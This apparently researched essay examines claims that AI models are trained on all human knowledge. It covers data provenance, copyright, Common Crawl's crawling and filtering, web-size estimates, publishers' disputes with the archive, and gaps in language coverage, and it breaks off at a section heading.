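# Are AI models trained on the corpus of human knowledge? The claim, the rights in the text, and the record of its origin

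## What the claim says and what data provenance means

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It gains most of this ability in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict each next token in a corpus, a collection of text that the developer has put together. AI companies, politicians and researchers often describe that corpus as human knowledge itself, or as nearly all of it.

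Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2023), gave one well-known version of the claim when he announced the chatbot Bard in February 2023. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, he wrote that Bard "seeks to combine the breadth of the world's knowledge" with Google's language models. This describes the product's aims. His next sentence explains that Bard draws on the web for fresh answers, which a chatbot can do by searching when someone asks a question. The post does not state what text Google trained the model on. Critics have still read it as a larger claim. Gleeson, in *AI's Incomplete Knowledge Base*, cites it as an instance of the "spurious" idea that AI lets people query "all the world's knowledge", although Pichai wrote "breadth" rather than "all".

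Elon Musk told an interviewer in January 2025 that "the cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training", according to *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data* (Rogelberg, 2025). Some months later, Musk announced a plan to have the model Grok rewrite that corpus. Researchers make similar claims with more hedging. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide to language models for academics, describes pretraining text as "essentially the whole web or at least a massive portion of it". In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, US senator Bernie Sanders writes that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity", and quotes OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, saying much the same.

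### Four readings

These people are not all making the same claim. Some wording implies that developers train models on everything humans know. Other wording implies that they train on everything humans have recorded, which is less, or only on a broad sample of those records. The wording can also be read as a moral claim that such text is a common inheritance and developers may therefore use it.

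One piece of unwritten knowledge is enough to refute the claim that AI models are trained on everything humans know, and examples are easy to find, such as a baker's feel for when dough is ready or a long-retired engineer's reason for putting a valve where it is. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), a paper on software assurance, illustrates this with a puzzle about naming an object from its shadows. The answer is a type of flat-folding paper cup that water fountains used to dispense, and solving the puzzle requires already knowing about such cups. According to the paper, language models learn from "digital shadows" of the world and have no access to what the records omit.

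*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) tries to express the same idea mathematically. It defines coverage as |K_train| / |K_world|, the ratio of the knowledge in the training corpus to the knowledge in the world, and notes that for any finite corpus this ratio falls to zero as K_world grows without bound. The result is correct but less informative than it looks, because it comes entirely from the assumption that K_world is unbounded. A corpus holding nearly everything known today would get the same score as a single pamphlet. There is also no unit for counting knowledge, so in practice coverage can be measured only against text or knowledge that somebody can list, such as the titles in a library catalogue.

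Musk's longer wording, in Nairametrics' *Elon Musk says all human data for AI training exhausted in 2024* (2025), shifts from knowledge to records. He said that "the entire internet, all books ever written, and all interesting videos" had run out. To support this, a developer would have to compare an inventory of its holdings with library catalogues, archives and some count of the web. A sizeable body of records that no developer has, such as hospital notes or unscanned parish registers, would be enough to refute it. Rogelberg's article itself contains evidence against the claim. It reports that companies were making deals with publications for access to their content, which would be odd if they had already used everything, although some of those deals may have bought legal cover for text a company already held. It also reports a forecast by the research group Epoch AI that developers would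 run out of publicly available text between 2028 and 2032, some years after Musk's date, and such text is only part of what people have recorded.

The claim about a broad sample is much easier to defend, but supporting it requires a breakdown of the corpus by source, language, period and subject. A few developers publish one. Barolo describes Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens from the research institute AI2, in which web pages make up 85.3 percent. Such corpora typically add computer code, digitised books, academic papers and Wikipedia to the web text. This makes them broad, but they may not be samples in the statistical sense, since nobody drew the pages at random from all recorded text. A corpus can also cover every subject while taking nearly all its text from a few kinds of source. Outsiders usually cannot check the makeup of the corpora used for the best-known commercial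 models. Barolo notes that the developers of these models tend to disclose a cutoff date, a token count or the main sources, and to keep the detailed composition private.

### The moral reading

The idea of a common inheritance joins a factual premise to a moral conclusion. The premise, which hardly anyone disputes, is that developers build models from text that generations of other people wrote. The conclusion is that developers may therefore use the text, but people who accept the premise draw quite different conclusions from it.

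Sanders concludes that the companies have "essentially" stolen the work of millions, and proposes a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest of them, payable in stock, so that the public would share in the wealth. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) addresses access rather than training, arguing that because the public produced the knowledge, people should be able to use the resulting models regardless of their means. It draws analogies to the public library and to the expiry of copyright, which eventually returns every work to the public.

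The most developed treatment is *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026). Williams, an astronomer, compares scholarly literature to the common lands of preindustrial England. The comparison gives developers one good argument, which is that a pasture can be overgrazed, but an article remains available to everyone else after a company copies it. Economists call such goods non-rivalrous. Williams grants this and still calls the AI companies "defectors". Commoners had particular rights, such as grazing animals or gathering firewood, under rules that their community enforced, so "common" did not mean that anyone could take any amount for any purpose. Commons that last generally have some boundary and some way of governing themselves.

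No measurement of a corpus could establish the moral conclusion, which also needs a principle that leads from shared origin to permission, but facts can weaken it. If much of the text belongs to living people, "inheritance" is a strange word for it. Consent matters too. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, observe that many of the people whose writing fills the web corpora never agreed to this use and do not know about it. Williams, drawing on work by Kandpal and Raffel, adds an economic point: if developers had to pay for the labour behind their training text, it would cost them more than everything else in making a model. Williams infers that the text supplies most of the model's value. This does not follow directly, because the cost of producing an input can differ greatly from what it contributes to the product.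 Still, the cost of that labour makes it hard to treat the text as a free gift of nature.

### How a corpus comes about, and where the record of origin gets lost

Data provenance is the record of where a text came from, how someone obtained it, on what terms, and what has happened to it since. It concerns both whose text a developer used and whether the developer obtained it properly. Some specialists define the term more narrowly. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of the field, uses "provenance" mainly for the origin of data and "lineage" for its later transformations. The wider sense is more useful here because how a developer acquired a text can matter as much as where it came from. If one developer buys a novel and scans it, and another downloads the same novel from a pirate site, both have the same words under the same copyright, and only the provenance differs.

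A decent provenance record for a web page would give the page's address, download date, author, publication date, any licence, and a list of what the developer's software then cut or changed. Few pages in a pretraining corpus have anything like it. The usual steps in preparing the text explain why, though their order varies a little from one developer to the next.

1. Collect. The developer crawls the web or, more often, starts from an existing archive. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of models, begins with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, an archive that people often take for the whole web.
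2. Extract the text. Software strips menus, advertisements, headers and footers from each page and keeps the main body.
3. Filter. Blocklists remove spam and pornography, and a classifier discards unwanted languages. *Olmo 3* keeps only documents that contain English.
4. Remove duplicates. In *CuraWeb* (2026), a corpus made from twelve years of the same archive, deleting exact copies cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. *Olmo 3* goes on to delete near-copies, and then passages that recur inside documents.
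5. Mix. The developer decides how much of each source to include, and may repeat the text it rates most highly.
6. Train. The model runs through the mixture, predicting each token from the ones before it.

The *CuraWeb* figures are also relevant to coverage. More than three quarters of the documents were copies of other documents, so a raw page count is a poor measure of how much distinct text a corpus holds. Developers also choose to filter out some text, so even one who had collected everything would not train on all of it.

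Most of the information about origin disappears when the software extracts the text. *CORTEX* (2026), a project for organising web corpora, reports that Resiliparse, the extraction tool that *CuraWeb* also uses, does not reliably keep details such as the publication date. *CORTEX* adds a second tool to recover them. Of the five processing pipelines it compares, only one extracts such metadata. Removing footers probably loses more information, because websites usually put their copyright notice or licence there. The web address often survives, but on its own it does not give the author or the terms of use.

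The later steps make the text's origin even harder to trace. When the same article appears on ten websites and the software keeps one copy, the address it keeps may belong to a site that copied the article. After training, the model's parameters contain no list of sources.

A developer also cannot easily repair the record later, so somebody has to write the information down at the start. *OriginBlame* (2026) presents a tool that tracks each training record back to its raw source, but lists as one limitation that users cannot add provenance to datasets that already exist.

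### Access and rights

Discussions of training text mix up four descriptions that need keeping apart.

Publicly available text is text that anyone can read without logging in or paying, such as an article on a local newspaper's free website. Public domain text has no copyright, either because it expired or because it never applied. *Pride and Prejudice*, published in 1813, is an example. Openly licensed text is under copyright, but its owner lets anyone reuse it on stated terms. For example, anyone may copy and adapt Wikipedia articles if they credit the source and release adaptations under the same kind of licence. Text under paid licence is text that a developer pays to use under a contract with the rightholder, such as a news agency's archive.

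Unlike the other terms, "publicly available" describes access to a text, not the rights in it. A newspaper holds the same copyright in a free article as in one behind a paywall. An eighteenth-century letter can be in the public domain even if it is locked in an archive where nobody can read it. A company that says it trains on publicly available data has therefore told readers how it could get the text, but not whether it had permission to use it.

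The confusion also appears in technical papers. *CORTEX* notes under the heading "Data License" that Common Crawl offers its archive free of charge for any purpose, including commercial use. Those are Common Crawl's terms, but Common Crawl did not write the pages and cannot give away the copyright of the people who did.

Developers can sort web text by rights, but it is laborious. *MixtureVitae* (2025), a corpus made mostly from permissively licensed sources, starts with a list of government and international websites, adds sites with known permissive licences, and then searches for pages that contain phrases like "CC-BY-SA" (a Creative Commons licence), excluding those marked "all rights reserved". The keyword search is the weak part, because whoever put a licence notice on a page may not have owned the text. According to *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), most large-scale pretraining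 still uses mass-collected text with little regard for licences.

### What copyright covers

Copyright protects the wording of a work but not its ideas or facts. In the United States, section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery" from protection. A historian who establishes the date of a battle can stop others from printing the chapter that reports it, but not from printing the date. Much of the dispute over training comes from how this rule applies to the technology. Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI Issue Brief* (2026) explains that developers copy large amounts of material so that a model can capture patterns in it, among them the structure of language and basic facts about the world. No one owns most of these patterns and facts, but to get at them the developer first has to copy the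 wording, which someone often does own. A defender of training can say that the model takes only what was always free, and a rightholder can answer, without contradicting this, that the copying still happened and that some models can reproduce passages word for word.

In the United States, whether copying of this kind needs permission generally depends on fair use, a rule that allows some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it does something new with the material; the nature of the work, with factual writing getting less protection than fiction; how much of the work was copied, which in pretraining is commonly all of it; and the effect on the market for the work or on its value. No formula combines these factors, so two judges can agree on the facts and reach different conclusions. *MixtureVitae*,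 for example, justifies including government websites by their public purpose, the type of content and the minimal effect on any market, which correspond to three of the four factors. A finding of fair use excuses only a particular use by a particular party and does not put the text in the public domain. Other countries have their own rules.

One can test the claim on an actual body of text by asking three questions. How much of a defined body of knowledge or writing does the text cover? Who holds rights in it, and on what terms did the developer use it? Can anyone show where each part came from? A text can do well on some of these questions and poorly on others. For example, a collection of Victorian novels with a scanning record for every volume would have few rights problems and a well-documented origin, but it would contain almost nothing of what people have learned since.

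## Common Crawl: an archive often taken for the whole web

Common Crawl is a small California nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2008. Anyone can download the copies for free from Amazon's cloud servers. By mid-2023 the archive held more than 9.5 petabytes, nearly all of it text and page code. Common Crawl releases a new crawl roughly every month, and the one for November 2026 has 2.2 billion pages.

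Most developers who disclose their sources get their web text from Common Crawl. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also run their own crawlers, which takes resources that smaller developers lack. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation, Baack (2024) checked 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had used some version of the archive. The number may be higher, since some developers disclosed too little to tell. The archive supplied more than 80 percent of the tokens for GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT.

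A search company has to copy much of the web to do its job, and a start-up cannot match that copy. Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007 to give researchers and small firms something like it. He was not thinking of language models. He had joined Google in 2003, when it bought a company he had co-founded, whose AdSense software matched advertisements to web pages. He left in 2007 because, as he later explained, he worried that Google's store of data could make it a "monopoly of innovation". He has chaired Common Crawl since its founding and was its only funder for most of its life. Until a few years ago, most of its users were researchers in various fields.

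This history explains why the archive is an awkward source of training text. Staff leave almost everything in because they cannot know what a user will need. The director gave the example of a researcher who needs the hate speech left in to measure how much of it there is in some country. Staff also try to stay within fair use. Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024), a conference paper from the same study, describes the crawl as a compromise between that aim and supporting analysis on a very large scale. The crawler takes only a sample of pages from each site and mostly leaves out images and PDFs. Even Wikipedia, which scores near the top of every ranking, is only partly included.

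### How the crawler chooses pages

Baack interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer in mid-2023, for about 40 minutes each. He also went through 376 mailing-list threads from 2020 to 2023 and searched older ones, back to 2011, by keyword. Common Crawl had three employees at the time, so two interviews are stronger evidence than they would be for a larger organisation.

Each crawl starts from a database of web addresses, which held about 25 billion in August 2023. Between 2013 and 2016, Common Crawl relied mainly on lists that other companies donated, especially the search start-up blekko. When the donations dwindled, its engineer automated the search for addresses. New ones now come from earlier crawls, from smaller crawls that only look for links, and from sitemaps, the lists of pages that many websites publish for search engines.

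The software then scores every domain (a site's registered name, such as bbc.co.uk) by its harmonic centrality, which measures how easily it can be reached by following links from other domains. The score is H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x), where d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from domain y to domain x, and the sum runs over all other domains. If 100 domains link to a site directly and another 1,000 can reach it in two steps, they add 100 + 500 = 600 to its score. Harmonic centrality treats all linking domains alike, whereas Google's PageRank gives more weight to links from important sites. Common Crawl's staff think harmonic centrality lets in less spam.

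Each page starts with its domain's score. The software adds points if the crawler has never fetched the page or has not fetched it for a while, and subtracts points if the crawler fetched it recently. It then sets a cut-off score that gives the crawl its planned size, and allots more pages to higher-scoring domains. The crawler requests the selected pages, except where a site blocks it, as Facebook and *The New York Times* do, and stores what the server sends back. It truncates very long files, at one mebibyte (about a million bytes) until March 2025 and at five since then.

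This system can find a page only if other pages link to it. If the only link to a blog is in a Facebook post, the crawler will never find the blog. Baack infers that communities with little presence online are less likely to be included, which seems right, although he did not measure it. Popular sites score high every month, so about half the addresses in each crawl are ones Common Crawl has fetched before. The crawler also misses anything posted and deleted between two crawls. Because it runs from the United States, multilingual sites often send it their English version.

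The engineer told Baack that people often say the archive contains the entire web and that this is "absolutely not true". He called its share "very, very small", judging by the number of addresses he knows exist. The archive is small partly by choice. The director said that a crawl ten times larger would reach further down the ranking and bring in more junk. Neither of them could give a percentage, because nobody knows how big the web is. The director called it "practically infinite". An online calendar, for example, can generate a new page for every day of every future year.

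Common Crawl's own statistics give a rough idea of what it leaves out. Its February 2026 crawl has pages from 37.1 million registered domains, while its map of links for the three months ending in February has 134.2 million, including some known only from links on other sites. Common Crawl therefore knows of far more sites than it visits in a month. But many of the domains known only from links are probably spam or long dead, so these figures don't show how much of the useful web the crawl misses.

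The archive does not cover the whole internet, as the engineer said, and it lacks records that nobody has put online, such as the unscanned parish registers. According to Baack, some AI developers nevertheless assume that it represents the "entire internet" and, by extension, treat it as a proxy for "all human knowledge".

### What filtering removes

Hardly anyone trains a model on the raw archive. Developers filter it, or more often use a version that somebody else has filtered.

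Language filters are the crudest. Most of the popular filtered versions of Common Crawl keep only English text, so they drop an excellent Portuguese page on tropical medicine along with the Portuguese spam.

Other filters apply simple rules. Google's Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, known as C4, keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark. This removes menus and buttons, but presumably also headings and a fair amount of poetry. C4 also drops any page that contains even one word from a crowdsourced list of obscenities, compiled mainly to catch pornography. Baack cites a 2021 study by Dodge and colleagues showing that such lists also remove harmless text from LGBTQIA+ communities. Words that are common on pornographic sites also appear in sexual health advice and in people's descriptions of themselves. Yet Dodge and colleagues also found thousands of Japanese patents in C4 that had been machine-translated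 into English.

A quality classifier is a program that compares each page with a reference collection and keeps the pages that resemble it. For Pile-CC, another popular version of the archive, the research group EleutherAI built its reference collection from the text of pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times. It then adjusted the required degree of resemblance to "filter our subset of CC to the size we needed". "Quality" therefore meant similarity to what Reddit users liked before April 2020. Baack objects that Reddit's users are mostly white and male, and that some of its communities were toxic. This is weaker evidence of loss than the findings on word lists, because it concerns who picked the reference pages, not which pages the classifier removed. A classifier can also go wrong by favouring pages that only look like good writing on the surface.

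Deduplication probably reduces coverage the least, because it is supposed to keep one copy of each text. But if the threshold for near-copies is loose, the software may treat two versions of a folk tale, or a law before and after an amendment, as the same document and remove one.

Some developers have tried to filter more carefully. RefinedWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, uses no quality classifiers. It excludes adult content using a list of 4.6 million web addresses, which the University of Toulouse maintains largely for schools, and a score for suspicious words in each page's address. A page is no longer removed because of one word in its text. Baack considers this an improvement worth pursuing, but points out that the list may have its own biases and that someone independent would have to check whether the result is any fairer.

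Developers reuse a few filtered versions of Common Crawl, so the same losses recur in many models. BigScience, an international collaboration, included filtered Common Crawl text in its large open corpus partly because leaving it out would "risk invalidating comparisons" with earlier models. Filtering also makes the text's origins harder to check. Common Crawl stores the server's full response for each page, which is a better record than most training corpora have, but many developers do not disclose which crawls they used or how they filtered them.

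### How much text there is

Calculating what share of the web a model has trained on requires an estimate of the web's total size. The best-known estimate is from Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). The figures here come from the paper's June 2024 revision, which changed both the method and the result.

They began with the indexed web, the pages that a search engine lists. Google does not publish the size of its index, so they inferred it from the number of results it reports for particular words. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million pages containing it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. They did this for 100 words, some common and some rare, and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The estimate depends on which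 Google count is used, because the programming interface, which they used, reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page.

The average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes, so 250 billion pages would hold roughly 440 trillion tokens. The published estimate is 510 trillion, presumably because it comes from a simulation over ranges of values, some of them lopsided. The same arithmetic gives about 130 trillion tokens for Common Crawl's 75 billion distinct addresses, which matches the published figure.

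The paper estimates the size of the whole web from the number of internet users. It estimates that users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, scales this to the number of users in other years, and adds up the years. The total of 3,100 trillion includes closed social media and private messages, so much of it is text that no crawler could or should reach. The inputs are rough. For instance, the paper converts an average WhatsApp message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, although its own rule of 0.8 words per token gives about seven. This error hardly matters for a total meant only to give the right order of magnitude, but the total's second digit means little.

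The table compares these stocks with the 36 trillion tokens on which Alibaba said in 2025 that it had trained its model Qwen 3.

| Body of text | Estimate, in trillions of tokens | Interval | 36 trillion as a share of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 (95%) | 28% |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 (95%) | 7% |
| Whole web, including private text | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 (95%) | 1% |
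| Usable public text, allowing for repetition | 300 | 100 to 1,000 (90%) | 12% |

The intervals matter more than the percentages because 36 trillion tokens could be anywhere from less than 2 percent to 28 percent of the indexed web, depending on where its size falls in the estimated range.

The figure of 300 trillion tokens is adjusted for quality and repetition, so it is not a count of distinct text. Villalobos and colleagues judged from filtering experiments that a developer can use between 10 and 40 percent of deduplicated web text without making the model noticeably worse. They then multiplied that usable portion by three to five, because a model keeps learning when it is trained on the same text several times. Middling values reduce 510 trillion tokens to about 100 trillion usable ones, and repetition raises that to about 300 trillion. Their 2022 version had put the stock of high-quality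 text at only about 10 trillion. In their summary of the revision, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) attribute the increase to findings that carefully filtered web pages could train a model better than curated collections, and that repetition did less harm than researchers had thought. An estimate of usable text therefore depends partly on what developers know how to use.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate the size of the indexed web by treating the archive as a representative sample, which they write is the Common Crawl team's intention. Common Crawl's own staff might not accept that assumption. In Baack's interviews, the engineer called the archive "reasonably representative" but also said that he understood the web less every year, and the director claimed only an "academic sampling". Villalobos and colleagues tested one way the assumption could be wrong. If the archive contains over twice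 as much English as the real web, their total should be 2.25 times larger, which would make the share for any model even smaller.

The percentages for Qwen 3 are best read as rough upper limits. They are rough because developers count tokens differently. Villalobos and colleagues compared several tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, and found that one needed about 50 percent more tokens than another for the same Chinese poetry, though the differences were small for English prose. The percentages are upper limits because a training total includes more than distinct human writing from the web, such as repeat passes over the same page, computer code from other sources, and text that other models generated. If these made up a third of the 36 trillion tokens, the remaining 24 trillion would be about 18 percent of the Common Crawl estimate instead of 28.

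The estimates are now more than two years old, and the archive has grown. The sixteen monthly crawls from August 2025 to November 2026 contain about 35.5 billion pages. If half of the addresses were new, as the engineer estimated for the 2023 crawls, they added about 18 billion addresses, or some 30 trillion tokens at the same length per page. That is nearly as much as Qwen 3's training corpus. Corpora have grown too. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Qwen 3's total a year later was 2.4 times as large, the same as the yearly growth rate that Villalobos and colleagues found for the period since 2010. Another year at that rate would bring the largest corpora to about 86 trillion tokens in spring 2026, or two thirds of the 2024 estimate for Common Crawl. This is only an extrapolation, and developers often publish too little to check it. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) note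 in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that when OpenAI released two downloadable models in August 2025, it described their training data only as "trillions of tokens" with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with Musk's statement that AI training had used up the entire internet by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to run out of usable public text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. The numbers are much weaker evidence against the claim that models train on a broad sample. Most of the untouched text is duplicates, advertising, chatter and private messages, and a corpus could leave out nine tenths of it and lose little that anyone would call knowledge. But nobody has measured how much knowledge the omitted text contains. The experiments behind the 10 to 40 percent range show that a model does about as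 well without the rest, but average performance would barely change if the corpus lost the only web page about a village's history.

### The dispute over paywalled articles

On November 4, 2025, *The Atlantic* published an investigation by Alex Reisner into the news articles in Common Crawl. Reisner's main finding, according to the trade publication PPC Land, was that the archive holds millions of articles that readers normally have to pay for, and that companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta could train on them. He also wrote that Common Crawl appeared to be lying to publishers who had asked it to remove their work.

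Common Crawl's executive director denied both charges the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025). He wrote that the crawler does not log in to websites, go "behind paywalls" or use any method to evade restrictions, and that it identifies itself openly and obeys sites that block it.

Skrenta's description of the crawler and Reisner's finding about the articles can both be true. On some news sites, the server sends the full article to everyone, and a script then hides it from visitors who have not subscribed. A crawler that saves the page's code without running the script receives the whole text. The archive then contains an article that an ordinary visitor cannot read, even though nobody has broken in. Such articles do not fit neatly under "publicly available text", because the publisher sends them to any machine that requests them but asks people to pay to read them.

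The charge about removals depends on what "remove" means. *The New York Times* and the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers in Denmark, had both asked Common Crawl to remove their articles. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Common Crawl agreed to remove the newspaper's content and confirmed the Danish request, but that *The Atlantic* found articles from both still available. Skrenta explained that Common Crawl cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, staff leave its pages out of later crawls and hide the old ones from the public search tools. He added that a search result of "no captures" reflects how the index works, not what the files contain.

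This may clear Common Crawl of lying, but it confirms most of what the publishers were complaining about. Developers building a corpus download whole crawls, so hiding a page from a search tool does not keep it from them. A publisher who looked up its own site and found "no captures" would naturally have concluded that the articles were gone. Skrenta's point about integrity is reasonable, since an archive that quietly rewrites its old files is less useful as a historical record. Still, Common Crawl could in principle issue new files without the disputed pages, so the obstacles are mainly cost and policy. Deleting the pages now would not remove them from the copies that developers have already made.

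The dispute widened in late April 2026, when the News/Media Alliance, a trade association of US publishers, wrote to Common Crawl on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and *USA Today*, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). According to its *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, the Alliance wants Common Crawl to delete articles when a publisher asks, prohibit the use of its archive for AI, and state on its website that it does not own the pages and cannot authorise anyone to use them. The last demand addresses the confusion in *CORTEX*, which presented Common Crawl's terms as the licence for the data. Prohibiting AI use would go much further, since it would also bar university researchers and cover pages that nobody has objected to sharing.

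In June a second trade association, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. Its members include the Associated Press, *The New York Times* and Fox, according to Search Engine Land's *Publishers push Common Crawl to stop collecting content for AI training*. The association's lawyers told Common Crawl to stop collecting and sharing members' protected content and to delete what it had. They rejected the idea that publishers should have to ask to be left out, writing that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime". They also complained that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed it was complying, then cited technical costs much later, and said they were considering whether such assurances amounted to legal misrepresentation.

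The publishers also point out that Common Crawl has accepted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic. Skrenta says these meet a small fraction of its needs and give the donors no influence over what it collects. He had earlier told *The Atlantic*, more bluntly, that publishers who did not want their content on the internet should not have put it there. Tobitt reports that Skrenta declined to comment on the June letter, though he told a Common Crawl forum that the organisation was helping to develop standards for website owners to express their preferences. Common Crawl has continued to release a new crawl every month.

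## Languages and unwritten knowledge: what the text leaves out

About 1.5 billion people speak English, and English is the main language of 41 percent of the pages in Common Crawl's March 2026 crawl. About 85 million people speak Tamil, which accounts for 0.049 percent of the pages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) compares these shares, taken from Common Crawl's own statistics, with speaker numbers to choose 30 languages for a test of language models. Hindi is not among them. *Holes in the web*, an October 2025 Aeon essay by the Cornell researcher Deepak Varuvel Dennison, reports that Hindi makes up 0.2 percent of Common Crawl's archive, though 7.5 percent of the world's population speaks it.

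The last column of the table converts each share into pages per thousand speakers, for a crawl of two billion pages.

| Language | Speakers, in millions | Share of pages, in percent | Pages per 1,000 speakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1,500 | 41.06 | 550 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 | 890 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99 | 91 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 35 |
| Hindi | about 615 | 0.2 | 7 |
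| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 | 12 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049 | 1,300 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 | 2,100 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 | 2.5 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 | 5 |

Icelandic has nearly 180 times as many pages per speaker as Tamil, so the size of a population is a poor guide to how much text it puts online. Income and schooling presumably matter, and so does the language people choose to write in. Burkert and colleagues point out that the Philippine web is largely in English, so some of what Tagalog speakers know appears in the archive in English.

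The small shares are also uncertain. Common Crawl labels each page with the main language its software detects, and the software recognises 160 of roughly 7,000 languages. The rest have no figure, even if pages in them exist. Burkert and colleagues warn that the count probably misses pages in non-Latin scripts. *CommonLID* (2026) compares eight language detectors, provides human-labelled web text in 109 languages, and reports that detectors still do poorly on many of them. But even if the software missed half of all Tamil pages, Tamil's true share would be only a tenth of a percent.

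The web may be less English than the archive. *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that in April 2026 English made up 20 percent of the whole web, Chinese 19 percent and Hindi 3.8 percent. These estimates account for sites that offer several language versions, whereas Common Crawl often receives only the English one. Much of OBDILCI's work rests on estimates, so its Hindi figure may be far off. If the figure is roughly right, the archive is a worse sample of the web than its size suggests, but a better crawler could collect a good deal more Hindi text.

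In *Expanding the Language and Cultural Coverage of Common Crawl* (Ortiz Suarez, 2024), Common Crawl acknowledged that its data had always leaned towards English and asked the public for web addresses of pages in other languages. *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (Vaughan, 2025) reports that 67 contributors had supplied about 4,700 by the following September. Each address can lead the crawler to many more pages, but the number is tiny compared with the billions already in the database. *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026) still lists overlooked languages as work in progress.

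The skew grows when people turn web pages into datasets. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, examined the language labels of 57,484 datasets on Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models and data. English made up 57 percent of the volume, and multilingual datasets that include English added another 30 percent. The labels name 7,934 languages, but 96 percent of those appear only inside multilingual collections. Uploaders write the labels themselves, and a label does not show how much text there is.

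New datasets may not add much new text either. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a language model built primarily for Tamil, finds that 58 percent of the Tamil in Google's C4 also appears in near-identical form in CulturaX, another web dataset. In sentence samples from eight other collections, between 29 and 83 percent of the text was already in the larger crawls. A developer who combined all of these would have much less Tamil than the number of sources suggests.

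### Dennison's argument and the medicinal plants

The language figures count against the claim only if some knowledge exists solely in the missing languages. A chemistry textbook in Tamil, for example, covers mostly the same material as one in English, so a corpus with only the English book is missing little chemistry.

Dennison argues that the training text leaves out a great deal of human knowledge. Communities develop detailed knowledge of their own plants, soils, buildings and illnesses, and pass it on in their own languages, often only in speech. Little of it reaches the web, where models could be trained on it. Dennison adds that models over-produce whatever is common in their training text, that people increasingly consult models instead of other sources, and that the models' output then fills the web from which developers train the next ones. Over several rounds, rare knowledge becomes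 harder to find, and people stop looking for it.

His main quantitative evidence is *Language extinction triggers the loss of unique medicinal knowledge*, a 2021 study by Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte. They assembled records of medicinal plants from North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea, covering 3,597 species and 236 Indigenous languages. They treated each pairing of a plant species with a category of medical use, such as a particular fig tree with digestive disorders, as one unit of knowledge. Of the 12,495 pairs, over 75 percent were reported by speakers of just one of the languages. The proportion was 73 percent in North America, 84 percent in New Guinea and 91 percent in northwest Amazonia. Most of the languages with unique knowledge were threatened, while most of the plants were not.

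Cámara-Leret and Bascompte's study is good evidence that knowledge will disappear from living communities when languages do. It is weaker evidence about what AI models lack, because it counted only plant uses that somebody had already written down. For North America they used Daniel Moerman's catalogue of Native American plant uses, and for northwest Amazonia *The Healing Forest* by Richard Schultes and Robert Raffauf, both in English. Training a model on those books would expose it to thousands of uses that only one community knew. The study had no way to count the uses that no researcher recorded, which are the ones a model could not have encountered.

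The 75 percent also depends on how thoroughly researchers asked. If a botanist recorded a remedy in one village and nobody asked about it in the next, the remedy counts as unique. The records list the treatments people reported, without any test of whether they worked. Dennison's father took a traditional herbal preparation instead of having surgery for a suspected tumour, which then disappeared. Dennison writes that he still does not know whether the herbs were the cause.

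Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text, so it doesn't explain why models favour common ideas in the way Dennison suggests. He imagines training text in which 60 percent of the favourite foods are pizza, 30 percent pasta and 10 percent biryani, and says that a model will name pizza more than 60 times in 100 because it learns to predict the most probable token. But if the true frequencies are p and the model's probabilities are q, the model's average error is −Σ p log q, which is smallest when q equals p. A perfectly pretrained model would therefore name pizza 60 times in 100 on average. The excess comes later, from software that always selects the likeliest token or from further training on people's ratings of answers. Dennison's observation may well hold for the chatbots people use, but developers could reduce this part of the problem without collecting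 more text.

### Tacit and oral knowledge

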